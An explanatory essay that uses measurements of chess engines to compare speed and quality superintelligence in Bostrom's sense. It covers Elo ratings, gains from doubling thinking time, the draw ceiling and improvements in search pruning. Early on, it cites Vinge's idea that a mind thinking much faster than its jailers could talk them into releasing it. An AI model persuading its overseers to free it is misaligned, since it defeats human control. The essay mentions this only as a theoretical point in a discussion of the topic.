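# What the history of chess engines shows about speed and quality superintelligence

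## Fast minds, better minds and the parts of a chess engine

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) distinguishes two forms that machine intelligence beyond the human level might take. Speed superintelligence would think as a person does but much faster, while quality superintelligence would think better. Chess engines, the programs that play chess, are one of the few cases where anyone can measure gains in speed and quality separately. A tester can give the same program more time, or run a better program on the same machine for the same time, and then count the games each version wins.

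Bostrom's book defines a superintelligence, in a passage quoted by *Superintelligence Reading Group*, as a mind that far outdoes human thinking in "virtually all domains of interest". No chess engine comes near that. Bostrom separated three forms of superintelligence, and users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, maintain a short entry on each. *Speed superintelligence* defines the first as a system that does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. *Quality superintelligence* defines the second as a system that is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". *Collective superintelligence* describes the third as a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general domains, vastly outstrips that of any existing cognitive system. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares the three forms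 to ways of being a better baker, who might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better ones.

*On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines a human mind running on a computer a million times faster than in a brain. It would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Would the result look like the work of a better mind, or only like a lot of ordinary work?

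In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for something beyond a human-equivalent mind running at a higher clock speed. He thought even the weak kind could be dangerous, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would eventually talk them into opening the door. But he suspected that the gap between weak and strong was profound. To illustrate it, he imagined a dog's mind sped up enormously and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would ever produce one human insight.

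Bostrom (1997), in *Genius dogs*, discussed the same animal and added a point on the other side. Any person of normal intelligence, with enough scrap paper, can act as a universal Turing machine, a theoretical computer that can carry out any computation. A fast enough person could therefore seemingly run the program of any mind a computer can run, however brilliant, by following the instructions line by line. Somebody would have to find that program first, and the person executing it need not understand it. *Superintelligence 5* reports a related view from the book, that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others. *FAQ*, a 1998 draft of answers to common questions about transhumanism, concedes that the line between the weak and strong kinds may not be clear-cut.

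If speed can replace quality in principle, the next question is how much speed it takes. This is hard to answer because, as *Superintelligence 5* points out, a person at ten times the speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but nobody knows what it would mean to multiply the quality of a mind by ten. For chess programs, at least, the amount of speed needed can be measured.

### How an engine chooses a move

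Most chess engines still follow the design in Shannon (1950), *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, began from the fact that chess has no dice or hidden cards, so every position is, with perfect play, a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. A player who could tell which at a glance would only need to try each legal move and keep one that preserved the best result. Such a rule exists for Nim, a game played with piles of matches, but nobody has one for chess. Without the rule, a machine could still play perfectly by following every line of play to its end. Shannon estimated the number of lines at 10^120, based on about thirty legal moves in a typical position and forty moves a side in a typical game.

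So perfect judgement would make calculation almost unnecessary, and unlimited calculation would make judgement unnecessary. Every practical engine mixes the two.

The evaluation is the part that judges a position, scoring it without looking further ahead. Shannon's sample formula counts nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for each pawn with a structural weakness, such as standing behind another pawn of its own colour, and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. The score is White's total minus Black's. If White has an extra rook and Black an extra knight, White leads by two points. If White also has two more weak pawns and ten fewer legal moves than Black, the score is zero. Shannon offered the smaller weights as rough estimates, and the whole formula only as an illustration.

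An evaluation of this kind goes badly wrong in the middle of an exchange. For example, if White has just taken Black's queen and Black is about to take White's, the count shows White nine points ahead for one move. The engine's other part, the search, corrects this by playing out moves and replies on an internal board and applying the evaluation only to the positions where it stops.

Shannon's diagram of the procedure has three possible moves for White and three replies to each, and the program evaluates all nine final positions. Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so each White move is worth only the lowest of its three scores. These are +1 for the first move, −7 for the second and −6 for the third, so White plays the first. This alternation of minimum and maximum is the minimax rule, and it extends to any depth. Programmers count depth in plies. A ply is one move by one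 side, so Shannon's diagram shows a search of two plies.

The number of positions an engine must evaluate rises steeply with search depth. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the example of a game with ten possible moves at every turn, where searching four plies means evaluating 10,000 positions and searching six means evaluating 1,000,000. A machine that evaluates a million positions a second would search six plies in one second, but would need a hundred seconds to search eight. A hundredfold speedup therefore adds two plies to what the machine can search in a given time, and a doubling adds about three tenths of a ply.

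Engines search deeper and deeper until they have to move, rather than fixing a depth in advance. Stockfish, a free engine developed by volunteers and for years among the strongest, searches to a depth of one ply, then two, then three, and so on. More time therefore lets it search deeper without any change to the program. Stockfish also skips most of the tree, through alpha-beta pruning and much more aggressive shortcuts, so its stated depth no longer means that it has examined every line to that depth.

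### What an Elo rating measures

To compare programs, testers use the scale that the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for human players. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, an article in the American Statistical Association's magazine *CHANCE*, derives the formula from a single convention: a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A lead of d points then means odds of 10^(d/400) to one, and turning odds into a share of the points gives

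E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where E is the expected score per game, with a win worth one and a draw worth a half. Equal players expect 0.50. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, a lead of 200 gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91.

The formula can be inverted to convert a score into a rating difference: d = 400 × log10(E/(1 − E)). Stockfish's documentation describes a 100-game match in which one engine wins 19, loses 2 and draws 79. The winner scores 58.5 points out of 100, which gives it a lead of about 60 Elo. Without the draws, it has won 19 games of 21, which would correspond to about 390 Elo. The draws hide most of the difference, and they become more common as play approaches perfection, so every rating curve flattens near the top.

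Ratings have a further weakness, which is that the formula uses only the differences between them. Adding a thousand points to every player's rating in a group would change no predictions, so a rating has meaning only within the pool of players who produced it. Thompson and colleagues compared Stockfish's rating of 3547 in July 2021 with the highest any human has reached, Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and concluded that the program was 665 points better. But Stockfish's rating comes from a pool of programs that play each other, and Carlsen's from a separate pool of people. Stockfish's developers think it is almost impossible to place their engine on the human scale, because a person would first have to get at least a handful of draws and wins against it.

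Even between two fixed programs, the rating difference depends on the test conditions. Stockfish's *Useful data*, a collection of the project's test results, includes matches between versions 17 and 14 under four sets of conditions. Engine testers start games from a book, a prepared list of opening positions, because two strong engines will otherwise draw nearly every game. Some books contain level positions, while others deliberately favour one side, and each engine takes a turn with the better side.

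| Time for each side | Opening book | Elo lead of Stockfish 17 | Lead counted in game pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s plus 0.1 s a move | favours one side | 165 | 185 |
| 10 s plus 0.1 s a move | roughly level | 108 | 155 |
| 60 s plus 0.6 s a move | favours one side | 164 | 221 |
| 60 s plus 0.6 s a move | roughly level | 72 | 205 |

The last column uses a measure that Stockfish's developers prefer for this purpose. The engines play each opening twice, swapping colours, and the measure compares the pairs of games won with the pairs lost. It ignores pairs that end level and gives double weight to pairs in which one engine won both games. It depends much less on the opening book than the Elo lead does. As the games get longer, the Elo lead shrinks from 108 to 72 on level openings and stays the same on lopsided ones, but the lead in game pairs grows on both books. The table could therefore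 be used to support either the claim that better programs lose their advantage when everyone has more time or the opposite claim.

The gain in the newest release, Stockfish 18, also looks small by one measure and large by another. It gained up to 46 Elo on version 17, which the Elo formula converts to a score of about 57 percent, but it won four times as many game pairs as it lost.

### Which gains are speed and which are quality

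Shannon had already noticed that a programmer can adjust a program's strength by changing the depth of calculation or by adding and removing terms in the evaluation. These adjustments correspond fairly well to Bostrom's speed and quality superintelligence. A program gains speed when it searches more nodes, or positions, per move with the same method and judgement. It makes little difference whether the extra nodes come from a faster processor or more time on the clock. Quality improves when the program judges each position more accurately at the same number of nodes. Shannon compared a machine with much speed and little quality to a beginner who knows some principles and has "tremendous energy and accuracy for calculation", but no experience of the game.

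Better search is harder to classify as a gain in speed or in quality. In the earlier example of a game with ten moves at every turn, suppose a new program could tell, without extra computation, which five are not worth examining. It would need 5^8, or 390,625, evaluations to search eight plies, instead of a hundred million. On the machine that manages a million evaluations a second, it would finish in under half a second, and the old program would need a processor more than two hundred times as fast to keep up. The improvement looks like pure speed from outside, but knowing which moves to ignore is also a large part of a strong player's skill. Shannon cites an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a chess master considered 44 positions in all before choosing a move. Ignoring moves also carries a risk that a faster processor does not, because the best move may be among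 the five the program discards. Shannon warns about moves that put a piece where the opponent can take it, which look bad at first sight but are often very strong.

The distinction between speed and quality therefore doesn't match the distinction between hardware and software. Stockfish's evaluation is a small neural network, NNUE, which the program updates after each move instead of computing it afresh. This shortcut is a software improvement whose only effect is speed. When the developers switched it off, the network gave the same scores as before, but the engine searched 46 percent fewer positions a second and lost about 68 Elo.

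Collective intelligence has a rough counterpart too. An engine can divide its search among several processor threads that run side by side. In an older set of Stockfish tests, eight threads beat one thread by 179 Elo, while a single thread with eight times as long to think beat the ordinary version by 218. Dividing the work brought about four fifths of the rating gain that the same multiple of time brought to one searcher. *Superintelligence 5* reasons to the same ordering for minds in general: a group must split its task into parts and pay for communication between them, so a comparably fast single mind should do at least as well. (The guide considers one possible exception, groups whose members bring different knowledge, and largely sets it aside, because one fast mind could vary its approach too.)

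Learning is the most obvious point at which the comparison with human-like minds fails. Shannon thought the design's chief weakness was that the machine would not learn from its mistakes, and that only a change to the program could improve its play. An engine given a thousand times as long to think examines more positions but judges them exactly as before. A person with a thousand years could study, take notes, notice recurring errors and change how they play. Measurements of an engine at several speeds show the value of extra thinking when nothing carries over from one move to the next. A fast human-level mind might gain more from the extra time.

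### Time odds

A match at time odds gives one side more thinking time than the other. Chess players have long used this handicap to make uneven games interesting, and it can also measure how much better one engine is than another. The equivalent time odds are the multiple of the better engine's time that the worse engine needs to draw level in a match, so they express a difference in quality as a difference in speed. The Stockfish project used this idea when it announced version 17, saying that somebody upgrading from version 14 could analyse games at least six times faster at roughly the same quality.

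The measure avoids some of the trouble with Elo. An even match means a rating difference of zero on any version of the scale, so there is no need to convert 165 points on one opening book into points on another. The book still has some influence. When Stockfish 17 had 10 seconds, version 14 needed between six and eight times as much time to match it with lopsided openings, and between four and six times as much with balanced ones.

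The length of the games matters far more. Stockfish's developers estimate that Stockfish 14 needs about six times as much time as Stockfish 17 to match it in the short games, and about sixteen times as much in games six times as long. The second figure is an extrapolation, since the largest handicap in the published results is eightfold, and Stockfish 17 still led by 46 Elo with that handicap on the lopsided book. Still, the results clearly show that the required handicap grows with the length of the games. On that book, Stockfish 17's lead at equal time was almost the same in short games (165 points) and long ones (164). Giving Stockfish 14 four times as much time reduced that lead by 124 points in the short games, but by only 76 in the long ones. Extra time helped Stockfish 14 less when it already had plenty, so it needed a larger speed advantage to make up for the same deficit in quality.

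## Giving the same program more time

Since the late 1970s, programmers have matched chess programs against copies of themselves that get less thinking time. Both sides run the same code, so any rating difference is a gain from speed. The usual measure is the gain per doubling, the Elo a program gains from twice the thinking time or twice the nodes. Published figures range from 14 to more than 300 Elo, and much of that spread depends on how well the program played before its time was doubled.

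### From Belle to Fritz

Ken Thompson and Joe Condon at Bell Laboratories built Belle, a special-purpose chess machine that was the world computer champion of its day. Thompson had it play itself in 20-game matches, with one side searching one ply deeper than the other. The three-ply version scored 4 points against the four-ply version, which scored 5.5 against the five-ply version. These scores correspond to Elo leads of 241 and 168 points for the deeper searcher. In a second experiment, every version from four plies to nine played every other. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) gives the average gain per extra ply as 246 Elo points in the first experiment and 217 in the second.

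The computer scientist Monty Newborn had suggested that doubling the speed of a program that examines every line to the same depth adds 100 rating points. If each extra ply requires examining 5.5 times as many positions, or about two and a half doublings, this rule predicts a gain of roughly 250 points per ply. Condon and Thompson found that the prediction held from four plies to six, but that ratings rose more slowly than predicted after that. Thompson recalled in 2005 that the gains were bound to level off, but that Belle was still improving rapidly with depth and nobody could tell at what depth the gains would start to shrink.

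Twenty games are too few to measure the lead precisely, though. By Heinz's formula for the margin of error, the score of 14.5 to 5.5 is compatible with a true lead of anything from about 20 to about 425 Elo. Later experiments also used too few games. A program called Zugzwang gained an average of 109 Elo per doubling over nine doublings, with no sign of flattening, but each match had only 50 games. Hitech gained 195 Elo a ply, while Lotech, a version of it with less chess knowledge, gained 232. Those matches had only 16 games each, too few to show that speed helps a program more when it has less knowledge. Heinz estimated that a tester needs at least 1,000 games a match to detect diminishing returns with any confidence, and concluded that nobody had yet done so.

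Heinz then played 14,650 games with Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time, again setting each version against one that searched one ply less. The six-ply version led the five-ply version by 159 Elo. The lead rose to 169 at the next step and then fell with each further ply, reaching 84 for the twelve-ply version against the eleven-ply version. From the first pairing to the last, the deeper version's share of wins fell from 56 to 36 percent and the share of draws rose from 31 to 52 percent, while its share of losses stayed near 11 percent. This was the first firm evidence that a chess program gains less from each additional ply.

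### Longer series on faster machines

*Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)* (Laskos, 2013) reports a much longer series of matches with Houdini 3, then one of the best engines. Kai Laskos, a regular on the TalkChess forum, limited the nodes per move rather than the time, so the computer's speed made no difference. The first six matches had about 5,000 games each, and the others had between 1,000 and 2,000 each. The table shows seven of the twelve doublings, with draw rates and win ratios calculated from Laskos's counts.

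| Nodes per move | Elo gain | Games drawn | Wins for each loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 | 16% | 11.0 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 237 | 23% | 7.8 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 179 | 33% | 5.8 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 | 43% | 4.7 |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 115 | 51% | 4.8 |
| 2 million to 4 million | 79 | 61% | 3.6 |
| 4 million to 8 million | 78 | 64% | 4.1 |

Houdini gained about 2,000 Elo from 4,096 times as many nodes, and more than two thirds of that came from the first six of the twelve doublings. Laskos found that the gain per doubling was close to 18,100/(ln N)², where N is the number of nodes per move. At 4 million nodes, ln N is about 15.2 and the formula gives 78 Elo. The gain given by the formula keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. For a single processor core of the time, Laskos extrapolated a gain per doubling of 45 Elo in games at forty moves in two hours and 25 Elo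 in games at forty moves in a week.

In 2016, a tester who posts as fastgm ran a similar series with the engine Komodo 9.3, varying the time control. The series, reported in *Doubling of time control*, started at 10 seconds a game plus a tenth of a second a move and doubled both eight times, with 3,000 games at each step. The successive gains were 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 Elo, a total of 766 Elo for 256 times as much time. The last match took more than 5,700 hours of thinking time, counting both sides.

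fastgm also recorded how deep Komodo searched. Each doubling added between 1.65 and 1.95 plies, with no downward trend. (Belle would have gained about 0.4 of a ply, but Komodo prunes so heavily that its plies are much cheaper.) So the gains didn't shrink because extra time stopped buying extra depth. Each extra ply was simply worth less, about 80 Elo in the shortest games and 27 in the longest.

Matches between copies of one program may exaggerate these gains, since the faster copy searches everything its opponent searches and a little more. In a smaller test quoted in *Elo points gain from doubling time*, Laskos gave the older Komodo 5 between half a second and four seconds a move against Houdini 3, which always had one second. Komodo 5 gained 107, 93 and 81 Elo from its three doublings. Komodo 9.3 gained a little over 100 per doubling against itself at similar speeds. These results suggest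 that matches between copies don't exaggerate the gains much, although the two tests used different versions of Komodo.

### More time or more processors

The older Stockfish tests of eight threads and of eight times the thinking time also give a gain per doubling, since eight times is three doublings. Uski, in *SMP SF Formula*, dates these tests to before the engine adopted a neural network. In games of 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds a move, the extra time gained 218 Elo, or 73 per doubling, and eight threads gained 179, or 60 per doubling. In games a sixth as long, Stockfish's developers measured a gain of 327 Elo for eight threads, and a single thread with eight times as long then beat the eight threads by another 66. The extra time was therefore worth about 393 Elo in total, or 131 per doubling, compared with 109 per doubling of threads. Both gains per doubling were nearly twice as large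 in the short games.

The threads gained less because a single search can use everything it has found so far to decide where to look next, while eight simultaneous searches duplicate some of each other's work. At 73 Elo per doubling, the eight threads in the longer games were worth about two and a half doublings, or a single processor running five and a half times as fast, so two and a half processors' worth of work was wasted. Duplication reduced the rating gain by about the same share at both game lengths.

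These tests also cast doubt on a better-known set of results. To estimate how well a modern program would have played on old computers, Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, started Stockfish 8 at 17.5 million nodes a move and halved its thinking time twelve times. The first halving lowered its rating by 14 Elo, the next three by 20, 28 and 35, and the last by 335. In total, Stockfish lost 1,399 Elo, while Houdini lost 2,000 over the same 4,096-fold reduction.

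The figure of 14 Elo at the top of this ladder comes from only 100 games. Even if three quarters of them were draws, the margin of error would be more than 30 Elo in either direction. The ladder's flat top, which has attracted attention, is therefore weak evidence that extra speed was already almost useless to an engine released in 2016. The Stockfish project measured a gain of 218 Elo, from 1,000 games, in the longer of its eight-times tests. Hippke's top three steps add up to only 62 Elo over almost the same range of nodes, if the project's computers examined about a million positions a second, as its developers assume.

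Part of the difference may come from the openings. The sample command in Hippke's post doesn't load an opening book, and engines that always start from the normal position draw far more often. The results are also uneven lower down the ladder, where neighbouring steps lowered the rating by 53, 175, 86 and 277 Elo despite matches of 1,000 games. On Hippke's machine the bottom step allowed about half a thousandth of a second a move, so if the engine was playing by the clock, ordinary delays in the computer could have decided games. The general shape, steep at the bottom and shallow at the top, matches every other large series, but the individual steps deserve little weight.

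One reader asked Hippke whether the flattening came from chess itself or from the way people build engines. Developers test each change in thousands of very fast games because they can't play thousands of slow ones, so they might be tuning their programs for short thinking times. Hippke agreed that the pattern depended on the engine and added the Houdini results to the graph to show how different the two curves were. Someone would have to measure several engines of different quality in the same way to settle the question.

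### The S-shaped curve

John Kominek's *The future of computer chess* (November 2025) comes closest to such a comparison. Kominek took five versions of Stockfish, from 1.31 to 16, and repeatedly doubled the nodes each could examine per move. The games started from Chess 324, a set of positions with the back-rank pieces rearranged, which the engine developer Larry Kaufman had recommended for testing. Kominek placed all five rating curves on the scale of CCRL, a long-running rating list for chess programs. The table gives each version's largest rating gain from a single doubling, and the score that gain implies against the same version with half the nodes.

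| Version | Largest gain per doubling | Score against the slower copy |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 1.31 | 100 | 64% |
| Stockfish 2.11 | 119 | 67% |
| Stockfish 5 | 150 | 70% |
| Stockfish 11 | 229 | 79% |
| Stockfish 16 | 319 | 86% |

Where a doubling helped it most, Stockfish 16, the newest of these programs, gained three times as much as the oldest. The Hitech and Lotech matches hinted at the opposite. A better program can make better use of extra speed, so the benefits of speed and quality multiply over part of the range. But Stockfish 16 makes its largest gain at very low node counts, far below what an ordinary computer provides.

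Kominek acknowledges that with fixed node counts, an engine can't save time on an easy move and use it on a hard one, and that the work per node changed by a factor of about two between versions. That is about one doubling, which is small compared with the differences between the curves. The method's advantage is that other people can repeat it on any computer. The peak gains still depend on the set-up. Laskos measured 303 Elo for Houdini 3, and no Stockfish version from around that time comes near this in Kominek's table.

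All five curves bend towards the same limit, close to 4000 on Kominek's scale, though better programs get there with fewer nodes. This fits Shannon's point that unlimited calculation makes judgement unnecessary, so every sound program should eventually reach the same strength.

A graph of rating against the number of doublings is a stretched S, so the gain per doubling, which is the slope, rises, peaks and then falls. Stockfish's matches between neighbouring search depths show all three stages. Its developers found that each extra ply was worth between 92 and 170 Elo up to a depth of seven. The gain peaked at 191 Elo for the eighth ply and 186 for the ninth, then fell to 52 by the eighteenth. The margins of error are between 7 and 14 Elo, so the rise and fall are both real.

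The gains from the first few plies also alternate. Adding the second, fourth and sixth plies gained 170, 146 and 153 Elo, but adding the third, fifth and seventh gained only 92, 109 and 131. This is probably because an even-numbered ply adds the opponent's reply, so the search is less likely to stop halfway through an exchange. The S probably bends at the bottom because, with very few nodes, both copies make so many elementary mistakes that searching slightly further ahead decides fewer games. In the middle, one copy finds threats that the other misses in almost every game, while at the top both find nearly everything that matters.

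According to Kominek, the researchers of Belle's era were measuring the middle of the curve. Their programs searched eight or nine plies at most, so they saw a nearly straight line, calculated its slope and argued about whether it was beginning to bend. Newborn's figure of 100 points per doubling described the programs he knew reasonably well, but it doesn't hold for all chess programs. Its match with Stockfish 1.31's gain at its steepest point is a coincidence.

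Kominek also used the graph to compare gains from software with gains from hardware. If computers double in speed every two years, going from 65,536 nodes to 67 million represents twenty years of hardware progress. Kominek judged that the newer versions had gained much more from better software than from speed alone. Another forum member, Thorsten Czub, objected that new machines had also brought more memory and storage, which made new methods possible. Kominek accepted this and added that Stockfish's developers use what amounts to a supercomputer to improve a program that people run on their phones. The curves only show how a given version performs with more nodes, so they leave out the computing used to create it.

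### Blind spots and the draw ceiling

The flattening at the top of the S could have two causes, with very different implications for fast minds. One is that the program has blind spots, mistakes that no practical amount of extra thinking corrects. For example, its evaluation might overrate a certain kind of position, or its pruning might keep discarding the right move. The other is the draw ceiling, where the program may keep improving but its results stop showing it because the slower copy already plays well enough to draw.

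More draws can flatten the curve even if the ratio of wins to losses stays the same. A copy that wins four games for every one it loses leads by 241 Elo if there are no draws, about 108 if half the games are draws, and only 21 if 90% are.

The ratio of wins to losses therefore helps separate the two causes. When both copies play well, a game usually has a winner only if one of them makes a losing mistake, so the faster copy's ratio of wins to losses shows how many such mistakes the slower copy makes for each one the faster copy makes. A steady ratio of four to one means that each doubling removes about three quarters of the remaining mistakes, however many draws there are. If the program is running into its own blind spots, both copies will keep making the same mistakes and the ratio will fall towards one to one.

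Adam Hair, another tester, made this comparison with the engine Gaviota. The results appear in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, a 2014 TalkChess discussion. Between 2,000 and 128,000 nodes a move, Gaviota's gain per doubling fell from 194 to 124 Elo. When Hair left out the draws, the gain fell only from 265 to 245. Draws therefore caused most of the decline in this range, and each doubling reduced Gaviota's mistakes almost as much at the high end as at the low end.

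Houdini's gain, by contrast, fell from 416 to 268 Elo over the same range even with draws excluded, so draws don't explain all of its decline. Beyond 128,000 nodes, it won between 3.6 and 5.4 games for each loss, and Laskos couldn't tell whether the ratio was still falling or had settled. Fritz 6 showed a clearer decline. Its seven-ply version won 5.6 games for each loss to the six-ply version, but its twelve-ply version won only 3.0 for each loss to the eleven-ply version.

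The Stockfish test with eight times the time again suggests a draw ceiling. The side with extra time won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5. It won 112 games for each loss, although its lead of 218 Elo looks moderate. If the gain was spread evenly over the three doublings, each one multiplied the ratio of wins to losses by almost five, about the same as for Houdini and Gaviota. With only five losses, the true factor could be anywhere from about three and a half to six and a half. This suggests that each doubling was still removing most of the old Stockfish's remaining mistakes, even though the improvement had become harder to see in Elo.

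A match between two copies of a program can hide errors they share, however. If both misjudge a position in the same way, neither punishes the mistake and the game may well end in a draw, so a shared blind spot would look like the draw ceiling. Matches against a different program, like the one between Komodo 5 and Houdini, are better at exposing such errors, but only if the opponent is strong enough to exploit them. If the gains from extra time flatten well below the level other programs have reached, the cause must be the program itself, because stronger play is possible.

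Another approach is to measure how often deeper search changes a program's choice of move, rather than how it affects game results. Heinz describes an experiment in which Robert Hyatt and Newborn had Crafty search 347 positions to fourteen plies. From the ninth ply onwards, each further ply changed Crafty's choice in 15 to 17 percent of the positions, and the rate hardly fell. Heinz found a steady rate of about 15 percent up to sixteen plies with another program, DarkThought. Deeper search was therefore still changing the programs' choices at depths where the Elo gains were shrinking. But a new move isn't necessarily a better one, and in a drawn position many moves are equally good.

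The programmer H. G. Muller proposed a more direct test, in which games start from positions on the brink of being won or lost. Even slightly better play should then change the result, and the problem with draws should disappear. Opening books that favour one side work on this principle, but they didn't remove the flattening altogether in the matches between Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 14. Nobody in these discussions published a full series of doublings with both kinds of book. Ideally, such a series would include wins, draws and losses for several engines, and a count of each engine's mistakes in endgames that computers have already solved.

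The length of a game also affects how often the better engine wins. Before Heinz's experiment, Andreas Junghanns and colleagues had argued that the programs of the 1990s made so many errors, in such long games, that the deeper searcher had plenty of chances to win even if each extra ply helped it less. On this view, the length of the games hid diminishing returns, though Heinz wasn't convinced by their statistics. Kominek argues that once two modern engines make only about one mistake in a thousand moves, most of their games contain no mistakes and end in draws. If a game of chess lasted a million moves, and an all-knowing referee awarded it to whichever side avoided an error for longer, there would be room for many more levels of skill above today's best.

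The top of the rating scale therefore depends partly on the rules and the choice of openings. Kominek expects the limit of 4000 to be nearer 4500 with openings that favour one side, and lower with the balanced ones that CCRL uses. Extrapolations from single engines disagree even more. Laskos extended the Houdini curve and put perfect play at about 4870 on the CCRL scale, but later guessed, when discussing Komodo, that further doublings would stop helping at 3700 to 3800. Another forum member fitted a different curve to fastgm's results, and it levels off at around 3360, less than 100 Elo above the slowest games in the series. Each of these estimates depends on the formula its author chose for the part of the curve that nobody has measured.

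Today's best engines are so close to the performance ceiling that extra speed barely improves their results in ordinary games. Blass (2026) says in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* that top engines now gain almost nothing from a doubling of speed, compared with about 70 Elo in the past. He gives no data, but on one rating list from March 2026, Stockfish 18 is only 10 Elo higher on four processor cores than on two, with around nine in ten games drawn. Blass guesses that engines would gain more from speed on a larger board, or if the rules didn't allow draws.

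## Better search and better evaluation on the same hardware

Chess programmers have also made their engines hundreds of Elo points stronger without giving them more time. Some of the gains came from search methods that find a good move after examining fewer positions, and others from judging each position more accurately. In August 2020, Stockfish's developers replaced its hand-written evaluation with a neural network. The engine then examined about half as many positions a second but became about 90 Elo stronger.

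### Reaching the same answer with less work

The oldest of these improvements is alpha-beta pruning, which dates from the 1950s. Shannon's diagram, with three moves for White and three replies to each, can illustrate it. The program examines all three replies to White's first move and finds that the move is worth +1. The first reply it examines to the second move scores −7. Black can choose that reply, so the second move is worth at most −7, and the program skips the other two replies. If the first reply it examines to the third move also scores +1 or lower, the program evaluates five positions instead of nine. It still chooses the same move, with the same score, as a full search would.

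Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, gives a formula for the best case, which Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore had proved. If every position has b legal moves and the program looks d plies ahead, plain minimax evaluates b^d final positions. Alpha-beta needs at least

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets round d/2 up and down when d is odd. For Shannon's diagram, b is 3 and d is 2, which gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5.

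The exponent halves because the program can prove a move is bad without examining every continuation. To reject a White move, it needs only one strong Black reply. It must then try all of White's next moves to check that none is a good answer, but again it needs only one strong Black reply to each. The program therefore searches all b moves on every other ply and only one move on the plies between.

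Marsland puts the average number of moves in a chess position at about 35. A plain search of eight plies would then evaluate 2.25 trillion positions, and a perfect alpha-beta search about three million. At a million evaluations a second, the plain search would take 26 days and the alpha-beta search three seconds. The formula also explains why an extra ply multiplied the work of programs like Belle by only about 5.5, close to the square root of 35.

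The program only gets this saving if it tries the best move first in every position. If it always tried the worst moves first, it could skip nothing, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. But a program that could already identify the best move wouldn't need to search, so programmers have put much of their effort into guessing a good order with little computation.

Programs usually search captures first, since a capture often refutes a bad move. They also keep a short list of "killer" moves that have just refuted other moves elsewhere in the search, and try them early in similar positions. The history heuristic, which Jonathan Schaeffer introduced in 1983, extends this idea by counting how often each move has caused a cutoff anywhere in the search. Plaat (2026) notes in *Learning to Play* that methods like this have gradually displaced game-specific rules.

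Searching to one ply, then two, then three helps with the ordering too, because each pass suggests which moves to try first in the next. Marsland reports that early experimenters were surprised to find that the passes together often took less time than one direct search to the final depth.

A transposition table saves further work by storing the result for each position, in case a different order of moves leads to it again. When Stockfish's developers cut version 15.1's table from 64 megabytes to one, the engine lost 48 Elo in one-minute games.

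With all these aids, the search trees of real programs come close to the theoretical minimum size. *Research Re* (2024) cites numerous reports of trees within 50 percent of that minimum. A program that uses only these methods gains speed without losing accuracy.

### Skipping moves that might matter

Programmers can save much more if they accept some risk of missing the best move. Until the mid-1970s, most chess programs tried to search as people do, picking a few plausible moves in each position and ignoring the rest. *Optimizing Selective Search in Chess* (David-Tabibi, Koppel and Netanyahu, 2010) describes how these programs began to lose to programs that tried every move, once those could search five plies or more. The selective programs kept overlooking tactics. Marsland advised in 1986 that such methods were generally unreliable and best avoided, although he thought that some were sound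 and that programmers had every reason to develop more.

Null-move pruning changed this in the early 1990s. Suppose it is White's turn and White is a rook ahead. Instead of trying all of White's moves, the program lets White pass and searches Black's replies two or three plies less deeply than usual. If White is still far enough ahead that Black would have avoided this line, the program stops searching the position. A real move is nearly always better than passing, so White's true score should be at least as high.

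This reasoning fails in zugzwang, where a player would do better to pass than to make any legal move. Programs therefore avoid the method in positions where zugzwang is likely. Zugzwang is rare enough in chess that the method was still worth using, and selective programs won every World Computer Chess Championship from 1992 until at least 2010.

The older selective programs rejected moves by how they looked, while null-move pruning rejects a position only after a short search of what the opponent could do. This is probably why it succeeded where they failed. Plaat similarly argues that the early programs relied on fixed rules and so too easily missed what would happen a few moves later.

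Late-move reductions take the idea further. The program sorts the moves by how promising they seem, then searches the first few to full depth and the rest less deeply. If a later move turns out better than expected, the program searches it again, traditionally to full depth (Chessprogramming wiki, *Late Move Reductions*). Futility pruning cuts lines near the end of the search if one side is so far behind that even a gain such as winning a knight wouldn't bring it level with a line the program has already found.

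In January 2020, Stockfish developer Joost VandeVondele updated the project's estimates of how much Elo each step in the search added, in a note preserved in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20200110-0231* (2020). In ten-second games, futility pruning added about 50 Elo, and another step, which discards moves when little depth remains, added about 200. Each estimate came from 20,000 games and has a margin of error of 3 Elo. The old Stockfish gained about 131 Elo per doubling of time in games of this length, so 200 Elo is about the gain from using a computer three times as fast.

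Even the settings of these rules make a large difference. David-Tabibi and colleagues took Falcon, a grandmaster-level program, and gave its search random settings, such as how much to reduce the depth after a null move. They then improved the settings with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best ones found so far. The resulting version beat the randomly set ones by 159 Elo over 1,000 games, although every version had the same evaluation. It also matched the original Falcon, whose programmers had spent eight years adjusting the settings by hand.

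Choosing which moves to neglect also takes some knowledge of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the paper that introduced the chess program AlphaZero, describes Stockfish's reductions as relying heavily on such knowledge.

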